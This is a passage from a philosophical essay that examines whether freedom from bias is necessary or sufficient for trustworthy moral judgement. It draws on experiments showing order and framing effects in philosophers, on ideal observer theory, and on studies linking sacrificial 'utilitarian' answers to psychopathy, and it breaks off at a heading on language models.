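| People outside universities | 53% | 68% |
| Academics in other fields | 55% | 71% |
| Philosophers | 54% | 73% |
| Philosophers with a doctorate and competence in ethics | 50% | 75% |

The ethicists shifted most, but the differences between groups are small enough to be chance. The other pairs of cases produced similar results.

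The philosophers then said whether they accepted the doctrine of double effect, which holds that it is worse to kill someone as a means of saving others than as a side effect of saving them. The doctrine is the standard justification for turning the trolley but not pushing the man. In *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement of the Famous "Doctrine of the Double Effect"*, Schwitzgebel (2012) reports that 62 per cent of philosophers who had read about the switch first accepted it, compared with 46 per cent of those who had read about the push first. When the order of the drunk-driver cases favoured the same answer as the order of the trolley cases, the figures were 70 and 28 per cent. Non-philosophers' answers about the doctrine did not depend on the order. Schwitzgebel suspects that some philosophers let the order influence their verdicts and then used their skill to find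 a principle that fitted.

That suspicion has weaker support than the order effect. In Schwitzgebel and Cushman's 2015 study, philosophers were about equally likely to accept the doctrine whether they saw the switch case first (59 per cent) or second (62 per cent). The study did again find that the order shifted their verdicts about the cases.

### Whether reflection and familiarity help

The later study had 497 participants with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. The researchers asked half of each group to consider arguments on both sides and imagine other ways of describing each case, and made them wait at least fifteen seconds before answering. These participants took about twice as long as the others, with a median of 98 seconds on the first trolley case compared with 49. The instructions and the delay did not detectably change the size of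 the order effect.

Wording mattered even more than order. In versions of the disease problem, 79 per cent of philosophers chose the gamble when they first read about deaths, but only 32 per cent did when they first read about people saved. The figures for other academics were 83 and 43 per cent. People's answers to the second problem moved towards the answers that others gave to the opposite wording, as if the first problem still influenced them. The earlier objection that "200 people will be saved" can mean "at least 200" does not explain this shift, because a reader who understood the words that way should do so whether the problem comes first or second.

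Among the philosophers Schwitzgebel and Cushman studied, 77 per cent already knew the trolley cases and the doctrine of double effect, 40 per cent said they had held a stable opinion about them, and 20 per cent considered themselves experts on them. None of these groups showed a smaller order effect. Among professors specialising in ethics, 26 per cent rated the two trolley cases alike when they saw the switch case first, and 56 per cent did so when they saw it second.

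The comparison between philosophers and other academics was large enough to reveal even a small advantage for the philosophers. The comparisons among kinds of philosopher were less sensitive and could have missed a moderate benefit of expertise. Schwitzgebel and Cushman admit that they still expect people who have written extensively on trolley cases to be immune, though they haven't found evidence of it.

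In *How not to test for philosophical expertise*, Rini finds the earlier results puzzling for a different reason. A philosopher who has taught the trolley cases for twenty years should remember her answer, whatever order the cases come in. If she doesn't, perhaps she never formed a settled view. Rini points out that philosophers are not supposed to build theories on unsettled reactions. John Rawls wanted them to use only "considered judgements", which are confident and stable, and to allow for their own prejudices. Philosophers might therefore have reactions as biased as anyone else's but use them better.

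This would be a good defence if philosophers could tell which of their reactions were stable. The people who claimed stable opinions in 2015 shifted as much as the rest, which suggests that many can't. Rini has replied that people filling in a questionnaire may use "stable" more loosely than philosophers do when choosing evidence for a theory. She is right that nobody has tested philosophers on the judgements they rely on in their own work.

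She also notes that most philosophers may not have shifted. The largest difference in acceptance of the doctrine was 42 percentage points, so at least 42 per cent of philosophers would have answered differently after the other order. The remaining 58 per cent may have given the same answer either way.

### Which effects ethicists show

Philosophers might also judge their own actions by a different standard from the one they apply to other people's. Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich (2013), in *Moral intuitions*, gave 62 professional philosophers and 40 undergraduates a story by Bernard Williams in which a captain is about to have twenty captives shot. The captain offers to free the rest if a visiting botanist shoots one of them. Some participants read that they were the botanist, and others read that the botanist was called Jim.

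Among the undergraduates, 19 per cent thought they would be obliged to shoot, while 53 per cent thought Jim would be. The philosophers showed the opposite pattern, as 36 per cent thought they would be obliged and 9 per cent thought Jim would be. In a trolley case put to another 49 philosophers, 89 per cent said that they would be permitted to turn the trolley, and 64 per cent said that a bystander called John would be. Tobia and colleagues concluded that philosophers' moral reactions differ from other people's but are not necessarily better.

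These groups were small, and the finding has not replicated well. Horvath and Wiegmann's *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* describes a larger study that tested expert ethicists and laypeople for five biases and found no sign of this one in either group. It also reports that another attempt to repeat the result failed.

In another of their scenarios, a man on a pier can make a noise to draw a shark away from five swimmers, but this will lead it past a fisherman, whom it will kill. Participants rated whether he should make a noise "which will result in" either the five being saved or the fisherman being killed. They also used a version of the disease problem. Their remaining tests were for mental accounting, the habit of treating equal costs differently according to which mental budget they belong to, and the decoy effect, in which adding an inferior option changes how people see the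 others.

In the table, "clear" means the effect passed a standard statistical test for a shift in either direction. "Weak" means it passed only a more lenient test for a shift in the predicted direction.

| Possible influence | Laypeople | Ethicists |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lives saved or lost in the disease problem | Clear | Clear |
| Saving or killing in the shark case | Clear | None found |
| Mental accounting | Weak | Weak |
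| A decoy option | Weak | Weak |
| Being the agent or watching one | None found | None found |

The shark case is the best evidence that ethicists have an advantage, but it isn't very good evidence. Finding an effect in one group and not in the other doesn't prove that the groups differ, and across all five scenarios the ethicists' smaller overall effect could have been due to chance. Horvath and Wiegmann acknowledge that the shark result would no longer be statistically significant if they corrected for having tested several effects. They would still bet that it is real, but they doubt that it helps philosophers much, since nobody could have known without the experiment which biases ethicists would resist.

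### Accepting that no human can be trusted

Combining these results with the necessity claim gives a short argument:

1. One can trust a reasoner's moral judgement only if the reasoner is free of bias.
2. No human reasoner is free of bias.
3. So one can't trust any human's moral judgement.

The experiments don't strictly prove the second step, because each showed only that some ethicists' judgements shifted. But Schwitzgebel points out that someone unaffected by the order of two cases may still be affected by her mood or by the race of the people involved. Hardly anyone would claim to resist every such influence.

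Most people will treat the conclusion as a reason to reject the first step. We are surer that torturing a child for fun is wrong than of any theory about whom to trust. Even philosophers with serious doubts about moral intuitions usually do not accept the conclusion. Kauppinen writes in *Who's Afraid of Trolleys?* that sceptics such as Edouard Machery use experiments like these to argue that normative ethics, as philosophers now practise it, is deeply problematic. One could agree with that and still trust a neighbour who says it would be wrong to read someone else's letters.

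A more thorough sceptic might accept the conclusion. She can do so without contradicting herself, even though her charge that the philosophers are biased relies on the human judgement that order is morally irrelevant. She doesn't need to trust that judgement, because we believe it and she is showing us what follows from our own beliefs. But then she has shown only that our beliefs conflict, and we can resolve the conflict by giving up the least plausible of them, which is surely the demand for complete freedom from bias.

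Her standard would also rule out much more than moral judgement. Zachary Horne and Jonathan Livengood, who criticised the research on philosophers, point out that perceptual judgements show order effects too. If any order effect were enough to discredit a source of evidence, we could not trust perception. Schwitzgebel agrees that what matters is how large and common the effects are.

The sceptic could reply that we can check what we see with a ruler or by touch, but have no such check on moral judgements. This difference makes the size of a moral bias harder to discover, but it doesn't follow that a small bias is as bad as a large one. The sceptic's position also doesn't help Ruth, who has to agree to the operation or refuse it. If no human judgement deserved any trust, she would have no basis for choosing either option.

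### How often framing changes a judgement

*The (un)reliability of moral judgments*, a survey posted on a forum for effective altruists, summarises the evidence as showing that some people's moral judgements depend in some cases on things they shouldn't. How worrying this is depends on how many people and cases are affected.

The philosopher Joanna Demaree-Cotton (2016) tried to estimate how likely framing is to change a person's moral judgement. She was replying to Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, who had argued that framing effects make moral intuitions too unreliable for us to be justified in believing them without further support. She chose this measure because a framing effect can be statistically significant even if it changes few people's judgements. In the studies she analysed, roughly 80 per cent of judgements would have been the same under either framing.

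The estimate is probably a little optimistic, because most such studies give different versions to different people and so measure only the net change. If ten people in a hundred switched from "wrong" to "permissible" and another ten switched the other way, the percentages would stay the same and the framing would seem to have had no effect.

Even so, under the accuracy limit, people can be right up to 90 per cent of the time when their judgements differ by 20 percentage points between two equally common wordings. Their actual accuracy depends on how often their stable judgements are right, which framing experiments cannot measure. Demaree-Cotton's figure is therefore evidence against one particular charge that moral intuitions are unreliable, but it does not establish that they are reliable.

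That figure is also an average. The gap for philosophers in the disease problem was 47 points, so if one of the options is right, their accuracy there is at most about 76 per cent. Framing usually does little harm, but someone who trusted every moral judgement equally for that reason would trust these answers too much.

The same amount of bias matters more when a conclusion depends on several judgements, which is why Schwitzgebel worries about philosophical arguments. Suppose an argument uses four intuitions about cases, and each has an independent 20 per cent chance of depending on how the case was framed. The chance that none does is 0.8⁴, or about 41 per cent. Ruth's neighbour may be trustworthy when he says it would be wrong to lie to her father about the operation, but much less so when he derives a theory of medical ethics from a series of unusual examples.

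### Knowing something despite a bias

Kelly argues that a biased belief can still be knowledge, using the example of people who are biased about pit bulls. A man might believe that all pit bulls are dangerous and keep believing it whatever he saw them do. If one runs at him, snarling and baring its teeth, he believes that this dog is dangerous, and it would be odd to deny that he knows it when an unprejudiced passer-by would know it from the same evidence.

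A person can be biased about a moral question and still know the answer. A tenant who detests landlords reads that one of them cut off an elderly couple's heating in January to make them leave. She would have found some reason to condemn him anyway, but she can still know that what he did was wrong. If a relevant bias made knowledge impossible, people with strong political loyalties would know almost nothing about what their opponents had done.

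But Ruth might not be able to rely on such a person even when he knows. If the man phones to say there is a dangerous pit bull in her garden, she learns only that there is a pit bull, because he would say the same of a sleeping one. She can't use his knowledge unless he also tells her what the dog is doing. So a person's verdict can be knowledge but worth little as testimony, and the necessity claim is about whether to trust a judgement, not whether it is knowledge.

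The man facing the dog may also resemble the man with the inner compass, who is right but, from his own point of view, only guessing. The man facing the dog may be unable to tell whether he believes it is dangerous because of its teeth or because of his prejudice. Even if he knows that the dog is dangerous, he may have no right to be confident that he knows.

This limits what Kelly's cases can prove, but it doesn't show that trustworthy judgement requires freedom from bias. The other guests at the party could trust the man with the compass on his record, without first establishing that he was unbiased. If Ruth learnt that the man who dislikes pit bulls correctly tells aggressive dogs from friendly ones in every other breed, she could trust him about Alsatians.

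### Partiality that morality requires

A different objection is that a person without bias would judge badly, because morality sometimes requires us to take sides. Williams imagined a man who can rescue only one of two people, one of whom is his wife. Williams thought the man should simply save her, and that he has had "one thought too many" if he saves her because he has worked out that a husband may save his wife in such a situation.

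Even if Williams is right, his example doesn't count against the claim that freedom from bias is necessary for trustworthy moral judgement. Someone who concludes from it that a good moral judge has to be biased is using "bias" for any kind of favouritism. A husband who gives his wife the priority that morality requires isn't biased in the pejorative sense, because he hasn't departed from any genuine norm. He would be more open to the charge if he treated her exactly like the stranger. A test for favouritism would count his priority for her as bias, so such a test is not always a test for bias.

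Partiality about facts is harder to explain away. Sarah Stroud has argued that being a good friend affects what we believe as well as what we do. Suppose money disappears from Ruth's father's account and a cousin accuses Ruth's sister Greta of taking it. If Ruth is loyal, she will look harder for an innocent explanation than she would if the suspect were a stranger. Perhaps she ought to, but she would then be departing from the norm that belief should follow the evidence, even if another norm excuses or requires it.

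This still doesn't help the opponent of the necessity claim, because nobody else should rely on Ruth's opinion about who took the money. Likewise, the referee whose family is under threat is right to fix the game, but we should ignore his calls. Even excellent moral reasons for being biased don't make the resulting judgement any more trustworthy. The argument from partiality is the weakest argument against the necessity claim.

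### How other people can correct a biased judge

The history of slavery provides a counterexample to the claim that trustworthy moral judgement requires freedom from bias. Many white abolitionists in Britain and America believed that black people were inferior to them. They were biased on a subject closely connected with slavery, yet they were right that slavery was wrong. If the claim were true, nobody at the time should have trusted their judgement.

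Elizabeth Anderson (2016), in *The Social Epistemology of Morality*, uses this history to ask how people overcome moral biases. She argues that people with power over others tend to reach moral conclusions that suit themselves, and that more argument among themselves does little to prevent this. Slave owners had intelligent defenders who could answer each objection with a passage of scripture or a prediction of economic ruin, but the owners were not accountable to the people they enslaved.

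According to Anderson, that began to change when enslaved people and their allies challenged them in ways they could not ignore. Former slaves published accounts of their lives, hundreds of thousands of people signed petitions, families stopped buying sugar grown by slaves, and enslaved people rebelled. Some of these challenges supplied arguments and evidence, such as first-hand testimony against the claim that slaves were content. Others made it harder to keep ignoring the question.

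Correction of this kind does not require unbiased participants. The sugar planter and the former slave each have an interest in the outcome, but they are likely to notice different facts and different weaknesses in each other's arguments. This process is less tidy than averaging two estimates with opposite biases. If one side has most of the votes and newspapers, the result may be no better than that side's opinion. From 1836 to 1844, the American House of Representatives set aside petitions against slavery without discussing them.

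A defender of the necessity claim could reply that in such cases we trust the procedure and not the biased individuals, so the procedure must be free of bias. But the procedures that ended slavery were biased in important respects. The British Parliament that voted for emancipation in 1833, for example, contained no former slaves and compensated the owners, yet it was right to decide that slavery should end.

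We know that the challenges corrected people's judgement and didn't just change it partly because they exposed false beliefs, which we can identify without first deciding whether slavery was wrong. We also rely on our own moral judgement. That would be a problem if we were trying to persuade the thorough sceptic, but she has already refused to trust anybody.

Individuals can correct for some of their own biases, as Rawls hoped, by making allowance for prejudices they know about. The experiments on philosophers suggest that they shouldn't expect too much from this. Fifteen seconds of solitary reflection had no detectable effect on order or framing effects, and years of experience gave little protection. Neither involves anyone who disagrees, and a colleague who had read the trolley cases in the opposite order might have helped more.

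### How small a bias has to be

Whether a bias is small depends on how close the judgement is. Participants in the 2015 study rated actions in trolley cases from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad), with 4 as neutral. Turning the trolley averaged 3.2 when participants read about it first and 4.2 when they read about it second, so the order moved the average from mildly good to mildly bad. Pushing the man averaged 5.5 when it came first and 5.2 when it came second. Order influenced this judgement too, but the average rating was bad in both orders.

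An order effect is therefore a good reason to distrust someone's verdict on the switch case, but a poor reason to distrust her verdict on the push case. If freedom from bias were necessary for trustworthy judgement, having the bias at all would make both verdicts untrustworthy. A weaker condition that allows for the difference is that a reasoner deserves trust on a particular question only if her biases are too small to change her answer or someone has corrected for them.

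Arden can satisfy this condition even though he is susceptible to framing. Ruth could tell him the operation's survival rate one day and its death rate another. If he opposes it both times, the wording has not decided his answer about her father, even if it often decides his answers about other patients. If he changes his mind, she could give him both figures together, or ask Birch to argue with him. She would have reason to disregard his verdict only if she couldn't do any of these things, or if she did them and his verdict still depended on which figure he had heard last.

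## Whether freedom from bias is sufficient for trustworthy moral judgement

Suppose Ruth found a doctor with no biases. The way cases were worded or ordered would not sway him, and he would gain nothing from the operation. If freedom from bias is sufficient, she could trust his moral judgement without learning anything else about him. The best argument for this claim comes from a theory that defines right and wrong by what an impartial judge would approve of.

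### The ideal observer

An ideal observer is an imagined judge, fully informed and impartial, whose reactions determine what is right. David Hume and Adam Smith used similar figures in the eighteenth century, and the philosopher Roderick Firth gave the best-known modern version in 1952. In *A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory*, Ben-Moshe quotes Firth's formula that calling an act wrong means any ideal observer would react to it in a certain way under certain conditions. Another philosopher, Richard Brandt, took the reaction to be a feeling such as approval.

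If ideal observer theory is true, an ideal observer can't be mistaken. Kawall (2006) explains in *On the Moral Epistemology of Ideal Observer Theories* that the observer's approval makes an act right, so the observer isn't detecting a rightness that was already there. A judge who met all of Firth's conditions would therefore deserve complete confidence. Kawall also reproduces Brandt's list of the theory's merits, including that it explains why we value "the advice of knowledgeable, impartial, and consistent persons".

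Brandt's phrase and Firth's conditions both include knowledge as well as impartiality. *The Artificial Moral Advisor* (Giubilini and Savulescu, 2017) lists six of Firth's conditions.

| Condition | What it demands | Does it concern bias? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Omniscient | He knows every non-moral fact | No |
| Omnipercipient | He can imagine and use all these facts at once | Only indirectly |
| Disinterested | He has no stake in which particular people benefit | Yes |
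| Dispassionate | He has no love or hatred for particular people | Yes |
| Consistent | He always reacts to the same act in the same way | Yes |
| Normal | He is otherwise like an ordinary human being | No |

Imagination can affect bias. Ruth can easily picture her own months of nursing, and if she pictured her father's pain as vividly, she might judge more fairly. But a judge could meet the third, fourth and fifth conditions while knowing and imagining very little. Firth's theory gives no reason to think such a judge would be right, so it doesn't support the claim that freedom from bias is enough.

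Firth limited the observer's knowledge to non-moral facts because his definition of "right" would have been circular if the observer had to know what is right. According to Giubilini and Savulescu, he also couldn't limit the observer's knowledge to the morally relevant facts, because he would then have needed to say in advance which facts are morally relevant.

A standard can be correct even if nobody meets it, so the common objection that no human being could be an ideal observer doesn't refute ideal observer theory. Giubilini and Savulescu agree that no human could be one, and propose software that would come closer. In response to the worry that a judge without attachments would disapprove of other people's, Kawall points out that someone with no favourites can still approve when a daughter puts her father first.

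### Rawls's competent judge

In 1951, Rawls described what he called a competent moral judge. This judge has at least average intelligence and knows the facts of the case, as well as what a sensible adult would be expected to know about the world. He looks for reasons on both sides and is willing to change his mind. He tries to know his own leanings and allow for them. He also understands, from experience or imagination, the human interests that conflict in the case.

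Rawls doesn't require freedom from bias. Arden might qualify if he knew that wording sways him and so always asked for both the survival rate and the death rate. Birch might not, if he had no idea what it is like to depend on one's daughter for every meal.

Rawls, like Firth, identifies his judge by qualities other than getting the right answers, since otherwise we would have to know the answers before we could find the judge. But he draws a weaker conclusion than Firth. He treats the considered verdicts of competent judges as evidence for working out moral principles, and he allows that some of these verdicts may be wrong and that a good principle may lead the judges to retract them.

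### When ideal observers disagree

Under Firth's formula, *any* ideal observer would react in the same way, which is a problem if two of them could react differently. Imagine that both know everything about Ruth's father. One cares most about relieving pain and approves of refusing the operation, while the other cares most about prolonging life and disapproves. Neither has a stake in the case or a fondness for anyone involved, and both are perfectly consistent. Refusing the operation is then neither right nor wrong by Firth's formula, because ideal observers don't all approve or all disapprove.

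A defender of Firth could reply that two observers who react differently must differ in some trait, and that the sixth condition, which requires the observer to be otherwise normal, rules out the unusual one. This works if one of them is indifferent to pain. But normal people also differ in how much weight they give to pain and to length of life. The defender could specify a single normal temperament, but choosing it would amount to deciding whether avoiding pain or living longer matters more.

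Brandt suggested a relativist version of the theory, in which an act can be right relative to one ideal observer and wrong relative to another. He thought it would keep most of the attractions of Firth's version. Ben-Moshe quotes a view from Thomas Carson that falls between objectivism and relativism and applies if ideal observers would agree on some moral issues but not others.

Carson's view is the most plausible of these, but it wouldn't help Ruth much. All ideal observers presumably condemn torturing a child for fun, but she already knows that is wrong. If they disagree about her father, she has to decide which observer has the right priorities, or at least priorities that she or her father shares. She can't decide this by asking which observer is less biased, since none of them is biased.

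### Unbiased judges who get it wrong

Real judges can be free of bias and still lack one of Firth's other qualities. Suppose the hospital sends Ruth an adviser called Ivo, who has no stake in the decision and would give the same advice about any other patient in the same condition. His advice is still bad, because he recommends the operation in the belief that recovery takes a fortnight, when it usually takes months.

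A defender of the sufficiency claim might say that an unbiased judge would notice that he lacked information and decline to answer, since overconfidence is itself a bias. That is a fair reply if Ivo should have known better. But if he read the figure in a respected textbook that contained a misprint, he would have good grounds for his confidence and still be wrong.

A judge can know the facts and still apply a bad standard even-handedly. Ben-Moshe builds on Smith's account of how people learn to judge their own conduct as an impartial bystander would. People first imagine a bystander from their own society, who corrects for misinformation and self-interest but may share that society's prejudices. A slave owner who consults this bystander may weigh interests fairly but count only those of other slave owners. Ben-Moshe's solution is a universal spectator, who counts the interests of everyone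 an act affects.

This is a good answer to the case of the slave owner, because leaving people out is a form of partiality, so he was biased. It doesn't help with someone who leaves nobody out and treats everybody badly, like Kelly's unbiased jerk. A review of Kelly's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews gives the real example of the American football coach Vince Lombardi. Forrest Gregg, one of his players, said that Lombardi treated them all the same, like dogs.

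A jerk can be a good judge if he knows that he is behaving badly. To be a counterexample to the claim that freedom from bias is enough, he must think that he owes people no better treatment. A ward manager might believe that no patient deserves an explanation of anything, and she might say the same if she were the patient. Her verdict never depends on who the patient is, but Ruth would be foolish to ask the manager how much to tell her father.

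The philosopher Sharon Street discusses an extreme case of a judge with bad values, a perfectly coherent version of the Roman emperor Caligula whom Allan Gibbard had imagined earlier. He values cruelty, none of his values conflict, and he makes no mistakes about the facts. Suppose he is also impartial, so that he wants as much suffering as possible, doesn't mind whose it is, and would agree to be tortured himself if that increased the total. He would pass any consistency test, because his answers don't depend on the wording, the order of the cases or the identity of the victims.

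Philosophers disagree about whether Caligula is making a mistake. Kantians say he couldn't exist, because anyone who values anything must, to be fully consistent, value other people too. Street, who follows Hume, thinks he could exist and would have reason to torture people, because in her view a person's reasons come from what that person values. Realists, who believe that moral facts don't depend on anyone's attitudes, reply that he would be wrong whatever he valued, because his victims' agony is a reason to stop and he fails to respond to it. On their view, his values can be consistent and still mistaken, just as a consistent set of beliefs about history can be false.

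The Kantian view would help the sufficiency claim most, because on that view a deep enough form of consistency rules out cruelty. But many philosophers reject the argument for it, and the consistency it requires is much harder to establish than consistency across rewordings of a question. On the other two views, Ruth should not consult Caligula. If the realists are right, he will tell her falsehoods. If Street is right, Caligula may be correct about his own reasons, but Ruth's reasons depend on her values, which differ from his.

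Firth could exclude Caligula by saying that he isn't normal. But being normal is different from being unbiased, so Firth would be conceding that freedom from bias is not enough. He would also be assuming that normal people have decent values, but in some societies it was normal to own slaves.

### Two definitions of an unbiased judge

The realist reply could rescue the sufficiency claim. If Caligula systematically fails to respond to reasons, he systematically departs from a genuine norm, so he is biased by Kelly's definition. The ward manager is biased for the same reason. The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews makes a similar point and finds it puzzling that Kelly calls his jerk unbiased. Even Ivo is biased if truth is a genuine norm, because his misprint always makes operations look better than they are.

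Suppose, then, that bias means any systematic departure from the moral truth, so an unbiased judge can go wrong only at random. This isn't enough for trust, because someone who answers every moral question by tossing a coin makes errors with no pattern but is right only half the time. If we also require the judge to make few random errors, the sufficiency claim means only that we can trust a judge who is rarely wrong, which nobody disputes.

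Consulting several judges reduces random errors in verdicts, as it does in estimates. If eleven judges are each right 60 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, the majority will be right about 75 per cent of the time. But if each judge decides by tossing a coin, the majority will be no more accurate than a single judge.

A greater difficulty is that nobody can apply this definition without knowing the moral truth. Ruth knows some of it, so she could test an adviser by asking about torture, and Caligula would fail at once. But she wants advice on a question she can't answer herself, and someone who is right about easy questions may be systematically wrong about harder ones. Many slave owners, for example, would have condemned theft and murder as firmly as anyone.

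Bias could instead mean any of several distortions that a tester can check for, such as the effects of wording, order, self-interest and favouritism. Ruth could use this definition, but it doesn't cover bad values. A judge whose values are stable and impartial will pass every test, even if those values are cruel.

| Judge | By the list of distortions | By systematic departure from moral truth |
| --- | --- | --- |
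| Ivo, who trusted a misprint | Unbiased | Biased |
| The ward manager | Unbiased | Biased |
| The coherent Caligula | Unbiased | Biased, if realists are right |
| The coin-tosser | Unbiased, though erratic | Unbiased |

Lengthening the list to avoid the dilemma would require a moral argument for each new item, as the disputes about omissions and family loyalty show. A tester could catch the slave owner, for example, by checking whether a judge counts everybody's interests. To catch Caligula, the list would have to include the claim that suffering is bad. It would then contain much of a moral theory, and people who disagreed about morality would disagree about who was biased.

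The sufficiency claim seems more plausible than it is because people easily confuse the two definitions of "unbiased". They call a judge unbiased because he has passed the tests on a list, then trust him as if he made no systematic errors of any kind.

### Who makes the fewest "errors"

Some psychologists have judged moral errors by a standard that assumes utilitarianism, the form of consequentialism that aims at the greatest total well-being. They count refusing to sacrifice one person to save several as an error. By this standard, as many as 90 per cent of people get the footbridge case wrong. In *The mismeasure of morals*, Bartels and Pizarro (2011) investigated what the people who get it "right" are like.

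In one study, 208 undergraduates responded to fourteen moral dilemmas. In one dilemma, villagers are hiding in a cellar from soldiers who will kill them all if they hear a baby cry, and the only way to keep her quiet is to smother her. Students answered on a scale from −2 (a firm no) to +2 (a firm yes). They also rated how far they agreed with statements from three personality scales. The first measured psychopathy, which involves low empathy, callousness and thrill-seeking, with statements such as "I like to see fist-fights". The second measured Machiavellianism, a cynical and manipulative attitude to others, and the third measured how meaningless life seemed to them.

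Willingness to sacrifice one person correlated with psychopathy (.38), Machiavellianism (.35) and finding life meaningless (.21). If the scores follow bell curves, then in about 62 per cent of random pairs of students, the one with the higher psychopathy score would also be more willing to make the sacrifice. The correlations remained after the researchers controlled for gender and for the wish to make a good impression. When one statistical model included all three traits, only psychopathy and Machiavellianism still predicted the answers.

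Critics of earlier research had complained that some dilemmas don't set utilitarianism against its rivals. Bartels and Pizarro therefore repeated the analysis with the seven dilemmas that had passed a check by philosophers. The correlations with psychopathy and Machiavellianism fell to .30 and .19 but remained statistically significant. For single dilemmas, the correlation with psychopathy was .26 for smothering the baby and .20 for the footbridge, but only .06 for derailing a runaway train into a garden where a man is asleep.

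Bartels and Pizarro object to using utilitarian answers as a measure of good moral judgement, since callous and manipulative people would then tend to count as the best judges. They don't conclude that utilitarianism is false, because the character of a theory's supporters can't show whether it is true. They also note that a person can give the utilitarian answer without holding the theory, for instance because he likes the idea of pushing someone off a bridge.

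Paytas (2014) argues in *Sometimes Psychopaths get it Right* that the study shows less than this. The students with "high" psychopathy scores were the top third of the sample, and may not have been especially callous. Even they favoured the sacrifice only slightly, averaging about 0.3 on a scale that went up to 2. The students also had to say whether they *would* push the man, which is a prediction and not a moral judgement. In nine of the fourteen dilemmas, the sacrifice also saved the student's own life, so selfish students had an obvious motive for choosing it.

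Paytas also argues, rightly, that we can't tell whether an answer is correct from the character of the people most likely to give it. The tenant who detests landlords was still right to condemn the landlord who cut off the heating. But the sufficiency claim is about which judges to trust, and for that a judge's motives matter. Even if pushing the man is right, someone who approves of it out of callousness will probably judge wrongly when the callous choice doesn't serve the greater good.

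### Whether the answers show concern for others

Kahane, Everett and colleagues (2015), in *‘Utilitarian’ judgments in sacrificial moral dilemmas do not reflect impartial concern*, looked for such differences in four online studies of Americans. If people approve of sacrificing one to save many because they care equally about everyone, they should also be more willing than others to help strangers in distant countries. But *Sidetracked by trolleys* points out that egoists, who care only about their own good, also reject many of the conventional moral rules, as utilitarians do. Someone who approves of pushing the stranger is willing to break a rule against killing, and might have either outlook.

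The table shows how several measures correlated with willingness to sacrifice one person in the dilemmas.

| Study | People | Measure | Correlation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 194 | Psychopathy | .29 |
| 1 | 194 | Tolerance of wrongdoing in business | .25 |
| 2 | 283 | Psychopathy | .22 |
| 2 | 283 | Gift to charity from an imaginary $100 bonus | −.12 |
| 2 | 283 | Identification with all humanity | −.10 |
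| 3 | 190 | Utilitarian views on real issues, such as aid to poor countries | .01 |
| 4 | 232 | Putting the greater good before oneself, family or country | About 0 |

In the first study, participants judged, for example, how acceptable it is for an underpaid executive to add about $3,000 a year to his expenses. Utilitarians might excuse some breaches of convention, so the later studies used questions about things utilitarians value. In the fourth, participants judged how wrong it would be to save one's own mother instead of an important peacemaker, or to buy a car instead of giving money to disaster victims. Their answers to such questions were almost unrelated to their answers about killing one person to save others.

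The second study also compared dilemmas in which the sacrifice would save the participant with dilemmas in which it would save only others, a difference that would not matter to an impartial judge. People with high psychopathy scores were more likely to say that they would go through with the sacrifice when their own lives were at stake. People with low scores were about equally likely to say so in both kinds of dilemma.

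The evidence for selfishness is weaker than the evidence against impartial concern. The correlation with identification with humanity was not statistically significant. The small correlation with imaginary gifts was no longer significant once Kahane and colleagues controlled for psychopathy. In the third study, psychopathy was not significantly linked to answers to the sacrificial dilemmas. In the fourth, participants could give up to a dollar of real money to charity, and the amount they gave was unrelated to psychopathy or to their answers in either kind of dilemma. Since 41 per cent of them gave nothing, this was not a very sensitive test. But people who were more willing to sacrifice one person did not clearly show more concern for humanity in general in any of the studies.

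*Beyond Sacrificial Harm* therefore treats willingness to harm and impartial concern as separate dimensions. It cites research which found that people who had given a kidney to a stranger had more empathic concern than others and were better at recognising fear in faces. Psychopathy is associated with less empathic concern and worse recognition of fear.

Conway, Goldstein-Greenwood and colleagues (2018) disagree, concluding in *Sacrificial utilitarian judgments do reflect concern for the greater good* that these judgements express genuine moral concern in both philosophers and ordinary people. They use process dissociation, which Conway et al. (2024), in *Is it fair to kill one to save five*, describe as giving each person two versions of a dilemma with different outcomes. For example, pushing a stranger might save five lives in one version and spare five people a sprained ankle in the other.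 Someone who doesn't mind pushing people may approve both times. Someone who cares about the results will approve only when lives are at stake, and someone who objects to the push itself will refuse both times. An ordinary footbridge question doesn't separate the first two, because both say yes.

The method is an improvement, but it doesn't reveal people's motives directly. Conway et al. say that its scores describe patterns in people's answers, not their philosophical commitments or the mental processes behind those answers. We also can't infer ordinary people's motives from those of philosophers. Philosophers who call themselves consequentialists endorse sacrificial harm more often than their colleagues, but the *Cognitive Science of Philosophy Symposium* points out that other people may endorse it for quite different reasons.

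Both sides can therefore accept that a callous person and a kind one may both approve of the push in the footbridge case. They would then make the same number of "errors" by a utilitarian standard, but Ruth would have much more reason to ask the kind one about her father.

### What else trust may need

Ruth needs an adviser who knows the relevant facts, and she can check this fairly easily. Before asking Ivo what she ought to do, she could ask him how long recovery takes and compare his answer with the hospital's records. How much he needs to know depends on the question. Someone who knows nothing about surgery could still give her good advice about whether to lie to her father.

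Checking whether his values are sound is harder, because Ruth has to use her own moral judgement. She could ask him about cases where she is sure of the answer, including some where callousness and kindness lead to different verdicts. His values need not be perfect, since some abolitionists thought black people inferior and were still right about slavery.

Kawall's defence of ideal observer theory also relies on good values. Critics object that ordinary people can't know how an omniscient being would react. Kawall replies that we only have to predict the reaction, and that people with enough knowledge and a good character can usually do so. He also considers a version in which the observer is virtuous as well as omniscient. This would exclude Caligula, but only by adding good values as a separate condition.

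An adviser may also need moral understanding, which means grasping why an answer is right. Kawall says that we are not "mere moral thermometers", because we can usually give reasons for our reactions. Suppose an adviser were a moral thermometer, with an excellent record but no idea why his verdicts were correct. Ruth could rely on him in ordinary cases, as the guests could rely on the man with the inner compass. But if her father had agreed to the operation on Monday and refused it on Tuesday, the adviser couldn't explain why that did or didn't matter. He also couldn't give her any reasons to pass on to Greta, who would want them.

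Finally, he has to tell Ruth what he really thinks. A doctor may judge the operation wrong but recommend it because he doesn't want to contradict the surgeon. Suppose he reaches the right verdict on 90 per cent of yes-or-no questions and, whether or not it is right, reports it honestly 80 per cent of the time and says the opposite otherwise. He will give Ruth the right answer in 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74 per cent of cases. Perfect judgement alone would raise that to 80 per cent, and perfect honesty alone would raise it to 90. If Ruth only needs to rely on him, it doesn't matter why he is honest. To trust him in the stronger sense, she would also have to believe that he is honest with her because he cares what happens to her father.

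## Measured biases in the moral judgements of language models

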